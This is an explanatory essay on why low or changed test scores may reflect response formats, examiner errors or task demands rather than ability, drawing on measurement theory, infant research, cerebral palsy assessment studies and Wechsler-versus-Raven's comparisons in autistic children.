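# Testing subjects who cannot respond in the expected way: what low and changed scores do and do not show

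## What a test score shows, and what else can change it

Psychological and educational tests measure ability indirectly, through responses such as speaking, pointing, drawing or writing. Inferring ability from these responses is usually straightforward because most test takers can speak, point and write. It becomes harder when a subject cannot give the response the test requires. A child with cerebral palsy, a lifelong disorder of movement, may know which picture shows an anchor but be unable to point to it. A patient with a brain injury may stay awake for only ten minutes of a forty-minute session. An AI model may work out the right answer but return it in a format that the scoring program rejects. In each case, a low score or a change in score between two dates has several possible explanations.

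Suppose a patient recovering from a stroke takes a 40-item vocabulary test in January, answers aloud, and gets 12 items right. In June the patient takes the test again but answers by eye gaze. A camera tracks where the eyes settle on a screen, and the examiner takes the picture looked at longest as the answer. This time the score is 22. The obvious explanation is that the patient's capacity has grown, where capacity means the ability the examiner wants to measure, here knowledge of words. Three other explanations also fit the two scores.

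One explanation is administration, which means how an examiner gives and scores a test: instructions, time limits, helpers, scoring rules and the response format, or the form that answers must take. The patient may have given ten more correct answers in June than in January because they could answer with their eyes instead of by speaking. Arousal, or how awake and alert the patient was, may also have differed. A sleepless night or a dose of sedative can lower the score of someone who knows the words. Five months also passed between the tests. By June the patient had already seen the items once, and may have remembered some of them or felt less nervous. The patient may also have regained some capacity through ordinary healing, in which case the eye-gaze equipment did not cause the improvement. The scores of 12 and 22 do not favour any one of these explanations, and several may be true together.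 Telling them apart takes further sessions that change one condition at a time.

### From capacity to score

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from educational measurement. The main reference work in the United States is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). *Validity*, the opening chapter of the 2014 edition, defines a construct as "the concept or characteristic that a test is designed to measure". The chapter applies validity to the interpretation of a score for a particular use, never to the test itself. So a score of 12 out of 40 may be good grounds for concluding that the patient cannot at present answer questions aloud, but poor grounds for concluding that the patient has lost most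 of their words. The 2014 edition is still current, and NCME's *Testing Standards* page lists no successor. A revision is under way. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the committee, and AERA and NCME have since asked their members to comment on proposed changes.

Several steps connect the construct to the score. To earn a point, the patient has to hear or see the question, understand what the examiner wants, keep it in mind, find the answer, be willing to give it, and produce a response the examiner can recognise. The examiner then has to record the response and apply the scoring rule. Knowledge of the word matters at only one of these steps, and a failure at any other produces the same zero. Messick (1995) made the general point in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that a score depends on the items, the person responding and the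 context of the assessment.

A task demand is anything a subject must do to show a capacity, beyond having it. Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025), in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, similarly distinguish target skills, which the tester wants to measure, from access skills, which the test taker needs in order to display them. Testers usually take access skills for granted. The barriers that Rodriguez and Thurlow list may be physical, perceptual, emotional or cognitive, and may lie in the item, the examiner or the setting.

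When such barriers affect some people more than others, scores differ for reasons unrelated to the capacity. These differences are called construct-irrelevant variance, and Messick described two forms. Construct-irrelevant difficulty makes scores invalidly low, as when a test of subject knowledge demands so much reading that poor readers fail it. Construct-irrelevant easiness makes scores invalidly high, as when a musician has already rehearsed the piece used in a sight-reading exercise. A careless item format may also contain clues to the answer. Messick also named an opposite fault, construct underrepresentation, in which a test is too narrow. An eye-gaze vocabulary test could easily have this fault, since "anchor" is much easier to show in a picture than "justice".

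Messick classed construct-irrelevant variance as reliable variance, which means that repeating a test averages out random error but not this variance. A patient whose slurred speech the examiner cannot make out will score low on Monday and again on Tuesday, and the agreement between the two scores will look like solid evidence of low capacity.

Whether a demand is irrelevant depends on the claim somebody wants to make, and Messick called the question "tricky and contentious". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers adopted as a goal in 1989. If an employer only wants to predict performance in a job that involves a lot of reading, a heavy reading load in the test is not a flaw.

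Test publishers try to keep testing conditions constant through standardisation, which means that every examiner uses the same instructions, time limits and scoring rules. ASHA's *Code of Fair Testing Practices in Education* gives the purpose as a comparable opportunity for all test takers to demonstrate what they know. Standardisation also makes norms possible. Norms are the scores of a reference group that took the test under the standard conditions, and examiners use them to compare a person's raw score with those of other people of, say, the same age. However, a spoken test gives a person who cannot speak almost no opportunity to show what they know, even though the procedure is the same for everyone. A new response format restores some of that opportunity, but it is unclear whether the old norms apply until somebody has tested a reference group in the new format.

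American guidance therefore separates accommodations from modifications. AERA's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines an accommodation as a change that does not alter the construct being measured, so scores remain comparable, and a modification as one that does alter it, so scores may not be comparable. NCME's *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (2025) gives the example of a law graduate with motor problems after a brain injury, who takes the bar exam on a laptop. The exam is meant to measure fitness to practise law, which does not depend on handwriting. Another example is a student with a severe visual impairment who has a reader for a history exam. In a reading test, the same reader would do some of the reading that the test is meant to measure.

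Whether the eye-gaze session in June is comparable to the laptop depends on what the patient had to do in January. If the January items required the patient to say the word from memory, and the June items only required recognising the right picture among several, the new format replaced recall with recognition, which is generally easier. The two scores would then measure somewhat different things.

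### Competence and performance

Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, drew a related distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the actual use of that language. Recordings of ordinary talk contain false starts, broken rules and changes of plan in mid-sentence. Chomsky did not take these as signs that speakers are ignorant of their grammar, because memory limits, distraction and shifts of attention also affect what people say. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an idealised speaker free of such conditions. Linguists therefore have to infer what speakers know from what they say, much as an examiner has to infer what a subject knows from a score.

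The distinction has since spread well beyond grammar. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate it so that it applies to AI systems without assuming that they "know" things as people do. Performance is how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or have the competence and still fail because of anxiety. Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers use the distinction almost exclusively to explain away successes, and rarely to question failures.

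Someone determined to credit a subject with a capacity could excuse any failure as "mere performance". Millière and Rathkopf limit this excuse with two conditions. A task demand is genuine if it degrades performance, and auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the capacity being tested. Researchers can test the first condition by lowering the demand and seeing whether scores rise. Millière and Rathkopf cite a study in which people had outperformed language models at matching subjects to verbs across nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no task-specific context. When Lampinen (2023) added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. The second condition requires a judgement about what the capacity means, which experiments alone cannot settle.

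Research on infants shows how hard that judgement can be. Object permanence is the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight, and the age at which infants seem to have it depends heavily on how researchers test for it. Dunn and Bremner (2019) summarise the controversy in *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*. One group of studies measures how long infants look. Baillargeon showed infants a drawbridge that seemed to swing through a hidden object, and infants as young as three and a half months looked longer at this impossible event. By eight months, infants also look longer when somebody retrieves an object from the wrong hiding place, which suggests that they keep track of where it went.

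Infants appear to understand less in studies that require them to search. In the A-not-B task, which the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget devised, an experimenter hides a toy at place A several times and lets the infant retrieve it, then hides it at place B while the infant watches. Nine-month-olds often reach for A again. Piaget concluded that their grasp of object permanence was still limited and fragile.

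But reaching for B takes more than knowing that the toy is there. The infant must also hold the new location in working memory and suppress a reach that has just succeeded several times, according to the review *Executive functioning in the first 24 months*. The psychologist Adele Diamond varied the memory demand by having a parent hold the infant's hands for a set delay between the hiding and the search. Infants who had made the A-not-B error stopped making it when Diamond cut the delay to two or three seconds, according to *A Pragmatic Turn in the Study of Early Executive Functions*. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* lists other factors that affect the error: the distance to the hiding places, how distinct the covers look, whether the prize is food or a toy, and how much crawling experience the infant has. The article questions why these factors should matter if the error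 reflects knowledge about objects.

Diamond's result is hard to reconcile with the view that these infants have no idea where the toy is, but it is compatible with a weaker version of Piaget's claim. A representation that fades after a few seconds is arguably fragile. If so, memory is part of the capacity being tested, and the delay is a relevant part of the test. Infants may also look longer at an event because it is more novel or eye-catching, without expecting anything about the hidden object. Reaching therefore probably underestimates what infants understand, and looking may overestimate it, but the size of each error cannot be worked out from the gap between the two measures.

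### Scores that move while the capacity stays put

A score can change because the chance level, the average score that blind guessing would produce, has changed. Suppose the patient had to give spoken definitions in January, where a guess almost never succeeds, and chose from four pictures per item in June. The chance level was then close to 0 in January and 10 out of 40 in June. A patient who still knew the same 12 words and guessed on the other 28 would on average get seven more right and score 19. The same patient would score 22 or higher about one time in seven. Most of the apparent recovery could therefore come from the new format.

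A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard, or the required response so far beyond the people taking it, that scores bunch at the bottom and no longer show differences or further decline. A practice effect is a gain that comes from having taken the test before. Examiners limit it by using alternate forms, which have different items of matched difficulty. Regression to the mean is the tendency of an extreme score to be followed by a more ordinary one, because the luck that helped make it extreme seldom recurs. If the patient's doctors ordered the June test *because* the January test had gone so badly, they should expect the score to improve somewhat even if the patient has not changed.

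A change of format can also hide an ability. Eye trackers lose accuracy when the head moves, and a stroke can take away part of the visual field. A patient who scored 22 aloud and then 12 by eye gaze might still know all the same words but be unable to see the pictures on the left of the screen. So an examiner who switches to a response that looks easier cannot assume that any remaining error makes the score too low, or that the higher of two scores is more accurate.

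### Checking the test itself

The *Validity* chapter recommends looking for rival hypotheses, which are other possible explanations for a score. Messick thought that studying how scores respond to experimental changes was probably more informative than the traditional approach of studying how test scores correlate with one another. Adding controls to a test applies this experimental approach.

A positive control runs the test on subjects who are known to have the capacity, to see how often the test detects it. For the eye-gaze test, healthy adults with a normal vocabulary could answer the 40 items using only their eyes. If they average 39, the format can work. If they average 25, the patient's 22 is close to a healthy adult's score and is weak evidence of impairment. Healthy adults have steady heads and full visual fields, so a stricter control would use people who share the patient's visual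 and motor problems and whose vocabulary the examiner can confirm in some other way.

In a sham control, the examiner runs the test where no genuine response is possible, to see how often the result is positive anyway. The examiner might show the four pictures without saying the word. A score well above 10 would then mean that something other than vocabulary was influencing the answers. Perhaps the correct picture tends to be the brightest, or a helper who knows the answer is adjusting the patient's head. From many such runs, the examiner can calculate a false-call rate, the share of cases without a genuine response that test positive.

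A scoring rule can pass one of these checks and fail the other. For example, a rule that accepted any glance at the correct picture, however brief, would miss almost no one who knew the word, but it would also give points to a patient whose eyes were only wandering across the screen.

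## Cerebral palsy: replacing the pointing finger

Cerebral palsy results from a brain injury before, during or soon after birth, and affects about two in every 1,000 children born. Multiple-choice picture tests require no speech, drawing or building, but the child still has to point to a picture. About a fifth of people with cerebral palsy struggle to do this because they have poor control of their hands, according to Stadskleiv, Latham and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Cognition and Language Using Alternative Response Modalities*. Other standard tests require fine hand movements. *Manual Abilities and Cognition in Children with Cerebral Palsy* includes the Bayley scales for infants and the Wechsler intelligence scale for children among these, and warns that it is sometimes unclear whether a low score reflects the child's thinking or hand control.

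Fewer than one in three children with cerebral palsy have a standardised cognitive assessment, as Karlsson, Honan and colleagues (2022) report in *A validation and acceptability study of cognitive testing*. Norway and Sweden are supposed to offer one to every child with cerebral palsy, but even there, children with the most severe motor impairments often do not get one. Examiners can test 62% of children with cerebral palsy in the standard way, and at least 80% if they change how the child answers, according to research summarised in *Improving the Health of Individuals With Cerebral Palsy*.

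Without a test, families and professionals have to guess at a child's cognitive ability, and the child's physical impairment is a poor guide. In spastic cerebral palsy, where the muscles are stiff, more severe motor impairment tends to go with more severe cognitive impairment. But in the dyskinetic form, where movements are involuntary, Karlsson and colleagues warn that severe motor and speech problems can lead people to underestimate the child. Stadskleiv and colleagues describe a woman who was thought by those around her to have a profound intellectual disability. Nobody had offered her a communication aid. In her mid-fifties she joined a research project on adults whose relatives struggled to interpret them, and the researchers tested her cognition. They found only a moderate impairment and an urgent need for a complex communication system. The mistake had lasted for decades, though one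 case cannot show how common such mistakes are.

### Four ways to answer

In partner-assisted scanning, the examiner sits beside the child, says a word such as "strawberry" and shows a page with four pictures. The examiner points to the first picture and asks, "Is it this one?" The child answers yes or no with a familiar signal, such as a nod, an upward look or a touch on a printed symbol. The examiner continues through all four pictures even if the child has already said yes, because stopping at the strawberry would reveal the right answer and prevent the child from changing their mind. A 40-item test therefore takes 160 yes-or-no questions. During each item, the child has to remember the word, compare pictures presented one at a time and wait for the right one.

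Eye-pointing involves less waiting. The examiner sits opposite and holds up a transparent sheet with a picture in each corner, then watches through the sheet to see where the child's eyes settle. The child sees all four pictures at once and can answer immediately. However, the child uses their eyes both to inspect the pictures and to choose one, and the examiner has to tell the two apart. Some answers are also hard to express by looking. *The UK C‐BiLLT* (Pennington, Potts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "put teddy in the box". A child can look at the teddy and then at the box, but the examiner cannot tell whether the child means in, on or under.

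Computers can take over some of the examiner's work. In switch scanning, a highlight moves from one option to the next, and the child presses a large button when it reaches the right one. This adds a timing problem, since a late press selects the wrong picture. In one study, children with cerebral palsy who were given two options per item chose a pace of about 1.6 seconds per option. At that pace, a child who wanted the last of four pictures would have to remember both the word and the choice for nearly five seconds before the highlight reached it.

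With eye-gaze control, the computer selects whatever the child looks at for long enough. Researchers also use it to test adults with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease of the motor nerves. The child does not have to wait through a queue of options, but must keep their gaze steady and avoid resting it on a picture just because it is attractive. To calibrate the eye-tracking camera, the child must also follow a dot around the screen, which some children cannot do. Karlsson and colleagues caution that operating such equipment takes mental work of its own, which the test is not meant to measure.

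Experts disagree about whether the published norms still apply after such changes. Stadskleiv and colleagues say that examiners can adapt multiple-choice tests to partner-assisted scanning or eye-pointing without compromising standardisation. Pennington and colleagues accept eye-pointing, but say that partner-assisted scanning adds processing demands and invalidates the standardisation. In the terms of the American testing standards, they disagree about whether scanning is an accommodation or a modification. The answer probably depends on the child. A child who uses scanning every day may hardly notice the extra demand, but one who is new to it may lose track of the question.

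### Mistakes in giving the test

These methods also give the examiner more to do, and so more chances to make mistakes. To count these mistakes, Stadskleiv and colleagues recruited students of special needs education in Oslo and of speech and language therapy in Manchester, most of whom had little experience of testing. They gave the students written or video instructions for both partner-assisted scanning and eye-pointing. The Oslo students spent a little over two minutes on the instructions for each method. Each student then gave a 40-item test of simple words and sentences to someone playing a child, who was a fellow student in Oslo and a professional in Manchester. The "children" sometimes answered wrongly on purpose. Two observers watched each of the 39 pairs and independently counted the examiner's errors.

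The observers' notes yielded 12 kinds of error:

- talking to the observers during the test
- disruptions, such as a ringing phone
- misusing the scoring form
- failing to introduce the task properly
- giving incomplete instructions
- misphrasing the question
- sitting in the wrong place
- holding the test material in the wrong place
- misusing the yes and no symbols
- skipping some of the answer options
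- a leading tone of voice
- a leading gaze

The count per pair, averaged over the two observers, ranged from 0 to 81.5 across both methods, with a mean of 28. The observers agreed closely. The two methods did not differ significantly in number of errors or in time, and each took about eight to nine minutes.

The first 12 pairs averaged 49 errors. Stadskleiv and colleagues then clarified two sentences in the written instructions and began showing the videos twice. The next eight Oslo pairs averaged 12 errors, and the 19 Manchester pairs averaged 21. Clearer instructions probably helped, although the Manchester sessions also differed in other ways. For instance, they did not use the printed yes and no symbols, which many Oslo pairs had ignored because answering aloud felt more natural.

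The total gives every error the same weight, but some errors distort a score far more than others. A ringing phone may briefly distract the child. An examiner who stresses "*this* one" at the strawberry, or looks at it while the child is deciding, gives away the answer. Leading tone occurred about 1.5 times per test on average and leading gaze about 0.6 times. Neither was common, but both raise scores. A partner in everyday conversation can reasonably help to build a message, but a test answer has to come from the child alone. In facilitated communication, helpers have composed whole messages without realising it.

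The people answering had no disability and knew all the words, so the study tests how well beginners deliver the two methods. It cannot show whether the resulting scores are valid for people with cerebral palsy.

### Why speed is hardest to adapt

Slow responses do not lower the score on an untimed vocabulary test, but they do on tests of processing speed, which measure how much a person gets done in a fixed time. The Wechsler Coding subtest, for example, gives a child 120 seconds to copy as many symbols as possible into boxes, following a key. A child with stiff hands will score low however fast they think. Replacing the pencil with a switch does not solve this, because the child must then wait for a highlight to reach the right symbol, and that wait also affects the score.

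Kaufman, Van Tubbergen and colleagues (2024), in *Visual inspection time as an accessible measure of processing speed*, avoided the problem by timing how long the child sees a figure and letting the child take as long as needed to answer. A figure with two legs of unequal length, like the Greek letter pi, appears on a screen for a fraction of a second before a second image covers it. The child then indicates which leg was longer. The computer shortens the exposure by 17 milliseconds after three correct answers in a row and lengthens it by 17 milliseconds after an error, until it settles near the shortest exposure at which the child can tell which leg is longer. Children answered with two arrow keys in one version and by switch scanning in the other.

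The study compared 45 children with cerebral palsy and 68 without. Among those with cerebral palsy, 22 had slow processing on the Wechsler subtests, defined as a score below the bottom tenth of the children without the condition. The switch version missed eight of these 22 and wrongly flagged three of the other 23. It is therefore a fallback for children who cannot take the ordinary test, as Kaufman and colleagues recommend.

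It is also not certain what the new task measures. Its results correlated significantly with the Wechsler scores only in the group with cerebral palsy. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the narrow spread of scores among the other children may have hidden a correlation, but also that the task may measure somewhat different things in different groups. One of these may be memory, because the figure has disappeared by the time the child answers, and slow scanning lengthens the delay.

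To check the new task against the Wechsler subtests, Kaufman and colleagues needed children who could do both. Forty of the 45 children had hand function in the two mildest categories, so the study included very few of those with the most to gain from the new task.

### The same people, two formats

The same difficulty affects most comparisons of response formats. Researchers usually follow the approach Karlsson and colleagues set out: they first check that both formats give similar scores in children without disabilities, then study the new format in the children who need it. In the first step, the scores mostly agree. Karlsson and colleagues cite a study of 27 children aged five and six, in which finger-pointing, eye-gaze and partner-assisted scanning gave similar scores, although scanning took longer. Stadskleiv and colleagues describe several studies with the same result, but each had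 only 27 to 48 participants and could easily have missed a modest difference.

Two ways of giving a test can also produce similar average scores but quite different scores for individuals. *Preliminary psychometric properties of a standard vocabulary test* (2022) compared ordinary answers with answers given through a brain-computer interface in 21 people aged 9 to 27, ten of whom had cerebral palsy. Labels beside the four pictures flashed in turn while the participant concentrated on one, and a cap of electrodes picked up the brain's response when that label flashed. Agreement was excellent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. The average gap was 2 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 15. But the gaps had a standard deviation of 6.3, so for about 95% of people the difference between the two scores would fall between 10 points in one direction and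 14 in the other.

Those 21 were only the people for whom the equipment worked. Another five children, all with cerebral palsy, could not complete the calibration, and four of them had marked attention difficulties. Everyone in the study could point or speak well enough to take the ordinary test.

Singh, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-tracking as a measure of receptive vocabulary in non-verbal children*, extended the comparison to children with severe impairments. They gave a 40-item Malay vocabulary test, with four pictures per item, to 15 children without disabilities and 15 children with cerebral palsy who spoke five words or fewer. Every child answered by pointing first and by eye tracking in a later session. Among the children without disabilities, the average score rose from 26.5 with pointing to 29.1 with eye tracking, and most gave largely the same answers both times. Their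 average kappa was 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because eye tracking always came second, practice could explain the small rise.

Among the children with cerebral palsy, average kappa was only 0.25. The average score rose from 15.3 to 19.7, which was not statistically significant, but individual scores changed a lot in both directions. Two children went from 0 to 36 and from 0 to 34. Practice can hardly explain gains that large, and Singh and colleagues point to the children's very limited hand movement. Five children did worse with eye tracking, one falling from 23 to 5. These five had calibrated well and enjoyed the practice games, but their attention faded during the test and they needed more and more breaks. Two others scored the same with both methods, but pointing took them much longer.

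The two formats were therefore equivalent for children without disabilities but not for children with cerebral palsy. Both formats worked for the children without disabilities, and their scores mainly reflected vocabulary. Among the children with cerebral palsy, each format failed for a different group. The comparison also left out children who could not use the equipment at all, because Singh and colleagues excluded five of the 20 children with cerebral palsy they had recruited when the camera could not calibrate their gaze.

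Another approach is to design a test for alternative responses from the start. Dutch researchers developed the Computer-Based Instrument for Low motor Language Testing (C-BiLLT) to measure how well a child understands spoken words and sentences. The child can answer by touch screen, eye gaze or switch. The examiner first checks whether the child can respond by holding up two familiar objects and asking the child to pick one. If the child does this reliably, later errors are easier to interpret because the child has a working way to answer. A child who fails this check may not know the words or may be unable to make the response.

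The evidence on the C-BiLLT still comes mostly from children without motor impairments. The Dutch researchers tested 806 of them and 87 children with cerebral palsy. For the UK version, the numbers were 424 and 24, and Pennington and colleagues included children with motor disorders only if they already had an established way of using a computer or communication aid. The scores of the children with motor disorders correlated at 0.77 with their scores on an older picture vocabulary test. This correlation is encouraging but not decisive, because a child with unsteady gaze could do badly on both tests even if they understood the words.

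In *Psychometric properties of the English language version of the C-BiLLT*, Bootsma, Campbell and colleagues (2023) found good results in 80 Canadian children without disabilities. But only four of nine children with cerebral palsy finished the test, partly because of long journeys and the pandemic. One child started with eye gaze, changed to a switch and ended by pointing, so the total for that one session combined three response formats.

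### What a score of 10 out of 40 leaves open

A child who guesses on 40 four-choice items will get 10 right on average, but may get more by luck. The probability of exactly *k* correct guesses is C(40, *k*) × 0.25^*k* × 0.75^(40−*k*), where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of 40. Adding these probabilities gives a 5.4% chance of 15 or more correct guesses and a 2.6% chance of 16 or more. By the usual 5% standard, a child needs at least 16 correct answers before an examiner can rule out guessing.

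A score below 16 does not show that the child was guessing or that the child knows no words. A child who knows four of the words and guesses at the other 36 will average 13, and will reach 16 only about one time in six. An unreliable response can also hide a larger vocabulary. If a child knows all 40 words, but the intended choice registers on only one item in five and the other responses are random, the child will average 8 + 32/4 = 16. A child with perfect control who knows eight words and guesses at the rest will have the same average. If none of the first child's intended choices register, the average falls to 10, the same as if the child knew none of the words.

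Two children in Singh and colleagues' study scored 0 when asked to answer by pointing. Someone who answered all 40 items at random would score 0 about once in 100,000 attempts, so these children were almost certainly not guessing. Most likely they gave few or no answers that the examiner could score.

By the threshold of 16, four of the 15 children with cerebral palsy in that study beat chance with both methods, four only by pointing and four only by eye tracking. If tested with either method alone, seven children would have looked as if they might be guessing, but four of those seven showed with the other method that they knew some of the words.

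The remaining three scored 2, 11 and 8 by pointing and 10, 14 and 15 by eye tracking. Singh and colleagues take the low scores by both methods as a sign that these children struggle with vocabulary. That may be right, but children for whom neither method works could get the same scores. An examiner could find out more by using the same method to ask for things each child certainly knows, such as their mother's face or their own cup. If the child chose correctly well above chance, the method would be working for that child, and the low scores would be much better evidence of a small vocabulary.

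## Autistic children: two intelligence tests, two different results

Most of the cerebral palsy studies kept the same test and changed how the child answered, but researchers studying autistic children have more often compared two different tests. Autism is a developmental condition that affects communication and social interaction. Between 25% and 30% of autistic children speak few words or none after the age of five, according to *Exploring the clinical features of minimally verbal autistic children* (Guerrera, Fucà and colleagues, 2025). Autistic children often score well below average on the Wechsler scales, the most widely used intelligence tests. Many of the same children score much higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test made up entirely of visual puzzles. Psychologists disagree about how large this gap is and which score better reflects a child's ability.

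### What each test requires

A Wechsler test combines scores from several subtests into an IQ, scaled so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The fourth edition of the children's version, the WISC-IV, has ten main subtests. In some, the child explains what words mean or repeats digits aloud, and in others, copies patterns with blocks or fills in symbols within a time limit. Each subtest has its own spoken instructions, as Soulières, Dawson and colleagues (2011) point out in *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence II*, so a child who has trouble following speech can lose points even when the answer requires no speech. The score also depends partly on the examiner's skill and judgement.

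Every item in Raven's is a grid of geometric designs with a piece missing, and the child chooses the piece that completes it from six or eight options. The standard version has 60 of these puzzles, which become steadily more complex, and no time limit. The examiner gives very little instruction, and the child does not have to speak. Psychologists regard Raven's as a leading measure of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Language can still help, because non-autistic people often use words to work out the puzzles.

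The two tests differ in instructions, response format, time limits and content. If a child does better on Raven's, any of these differences could be the reason.

### A gap that non-autistic children did not show

Dawson, Soulières and colleagues (2007), in *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence*, gave both tests to 38 autistic children. The children scored on average 30 percentile points higher on Raven's than on the Wechsler scales, and a few scored more than 70 points higher. A percentile is the percentage of the reference group that scored lower, so a child with a 30-point gap could be at the 25th percentile on the Wechsler scales and the 55th on Raven's. Bower, in *Hidden Smarts*, reports that a third of the children counted as "low functioning" by their Wechsler scores, but only 5% did by their Raven's scores. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Measuring Intelligence* adds that a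 third scored above the 90th percentile on Raven's, while none did on the Wechsler test. One child was at the 24th percentile on the Wechsler test and the 94th on Raven's.

Dawson and colleagues also tested 24 non-autistic children, who showed no such gap. They needed this comparison to link the gap to autism, because if the Raven's norms were too generous, any child would have scored higher on Raven's. In a 2009 conference abstract, Mottron, Soulières and colleagues, from the same team, gave typical figures for non-autistic children: 24 of them averaged the 70th percentile on the Wechsler test and the 72nd on Raven's.

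Two main explanations could account for a gap between the scores in the autistic group and none in the comparison group. The Wechsler test may underestimate autistic children's intelligence because it requires skills that have little to do with intelligence, such as following spoken instructions. Or Raven's may overestimate their general ability because it tests something autistic children are especially good at.

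*Autism-Specific Covariation in Perceptual Performances* reports that children with impaired hearing score in the average range on Raven's but in the range for intellectual disability on the Wechsler verbal scale. Their hearing is an obvious reason for the low verbal score. The reason for an autistic child's low score is harder to identify, because autism affects communication, learning and perception together.

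In *Does WISC-IV Underestimate the Intelligence of Autistic Children?* (2014), Nader, Courchesne and colleagues repeated the comparison with the newer Wechsler edition. They examined the records of 25 autistic and 22 non-autistic children. The autistic children averaged the 21st percentile on the WISC-IV and the 60th on Raven's, while the non-autistic children averaged the 75th and 73rd. Four of the autistic children had Wechsler scores in the range for intellectual disability, but none scored that low on Raven's. Eleven of the 25 had taken the tests on different dates, so Nader and colleagues also ran the analysis without the children whose tests were more than a year apart, and they got the same result.

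The WISC-IV also gives separate scores for four kinds of ability. The autistic children averaged 101.5 on perceptual reasoning, which uses visual puzzles, two-thirds of them untimed. They averaged 84 on verbal comprehension, 87 on working memory and 88 on processing speed. Their low overall IQ therefore came from the parts that rely on speech, memory and speed. But these parts test different abilities from the visual puzzles, so the scores do not show whether the children lacked the answers or had difficulty giving them. An examiner could investigate this by testing the same words in two ways, once by asking children to define them aloud and once by asking them to choose pictures, and comparing how much the scores of autistic and non-autistic children change.

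### Children whom schools considered untestable

All the autistic children in Nader and colleagues' study could complete the Wechsler test. Courchesne, Meilleur and colleagues (2015), in *Autistic children at risk of being underestimated*, studied children who could not complete it. The 30 children were aged 6 to 12 and attended two specialised schools in the Montreal area. Twelve used no meaningful words, ten used single words, and eight had fewer than five two-word phrases. Many could not point.

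A child who cannot complete a standard test may be recorded as "untestable". The word means that testers failed to obtain a score, but Courchesne and colleagues say that people had taken it to mean that such children had extremely limited potential. Schools treated them as low functioning, and they were considered too old for popular treatments to help much.

Courchesne and colleagues used a version of Raven's with 36 puzzles on boards. The child completes each pattern by putting one of six loose pieces into a hole, rather than by pointing or using a letter board with a helper's support. The examiner gave no spoken instructions. Children who did not understand what to do practised with ordinary jigsaws, then with easy homemade puzzles. Sessions lasted 15 to 25 minutes at school, with a familiar educator present if necessary. During the test, children who were used to rewards for their work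 received one for any answer, right or wrong, so the rewards gave no clue to the correct piece.

None of the 30 children completed the WISC-IV, even though the examiners attempted only the five subtests that need no spoken answer. Six completed at least one subtest. On the Raven's boards, 26 children obtained a score. Seventeen scored at or above the 5th percentile (an IQ of about 75), and eight of these were at or above the 50th. Three reached the 90th.

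The children also looked for shapes hidden in larger pictures, and those who found more of them tended to do better on Raven's (a correlation of 0.72). This correlation would be unlikely if the children had been placing pieces at random. But guessing is hard to rule out for the lowest scorers. A child who guesses on every item will get six of the 36 right on average, and the lowest score was 8, which a guessing child would reach or exceed about one time in four. Courchesne and colleagues accept that the low scorers may have very limited abilities, or that the test may not have measured their abilities properly. For example, a child whose teachers have trained them to put every piece of the same shape into a slot may do the same here, without choosing an answer.

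### Objections to the higher score

Bölte, Dziobek and Poustka (2009), in *Brief Report*, questioned how general the gap between the two tests is. They compared scores on both tests for 48 autistic people, 28 people with other psychiatric diagnoses and 25 people with neither. The autistic group averaged an IQ of 72 on the Wechsler scales and 82 on Raven's, while each of the other two groups averaged about the same on both tests. The autistic group's gap was 9 percentile points, far below the 30 that Dawson and colleagues had reported.

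Percentiles make this disagreement look larger than it is. Few people score near the bottom of the IQ scale, so someone whose score rises from 72 to 82 passes only about 9% of the population. Many more people score near the middle, so a rise of about 12 points there is enough to pass 30%. In IQ points, the gap that Bölte and colleagues found may therefore not be much smaller than the earlier one.

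Their stronger objection is that the gap appeared among the 32 autistic people whose Wechsler IQ was below 85 but not among the 16 who scored higher. Regression to the mean could explain part of this pattern, because Bölte and colleagues grouped people by one of the two scores they were comparing. The 15 people in their clinical comparison group with Wechsler IQs below 85 did not score higher on Raven's. But the correlation between the two tests was 0.99 in the clinical group, compared with 0.74 in the autistic group, so there was much less room for regression in the clinical group. Its results therefore do not rule out regression among the autistic participants.

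Results are also uneven among people with Asperger syndrome, a former diagnosis for autistic people whose speech was not delayed. Soulières and colleagues tested 32 adults with this diagnosis, who averaged the 47th percentile on the Wechsler test and the 74th on Raven's. Non-autistic adults also did better on Raven's, but by 12 percentile points rather than 27. The gap among 25 children with Asperger syndrome was only 7 points, not significantly larger than the 3-point gap among non-autistic children. Two years earlier, Mottron and colleagues had reported a significant 12-point gap in a slightly smaller group of children with the diagnosis.

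Another objection is that Raven's measures one kind of reasoning, whereas the Wechsler scales also cover vocabulary, memory and speed. Bölte and colleagues therefore recommend the Wechsler scales as the first choice for autistic people with average or higher IQs, with Raven's as an additional test for those who score low. They warn that Raven's alone could underestimate people with Asperger syndrome, whose strengths are often verbal.

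The psychologist Uta Frith suggested to Bower that autistic children learn less from other people because they lack social insight, and so succeed only on tasks that need no explanation. If so, a low Wechsler score may correctly show that a child has missed knowledge and skills that other children pick up, but it would still be a poor guide to how well the child can reason about a new problem.

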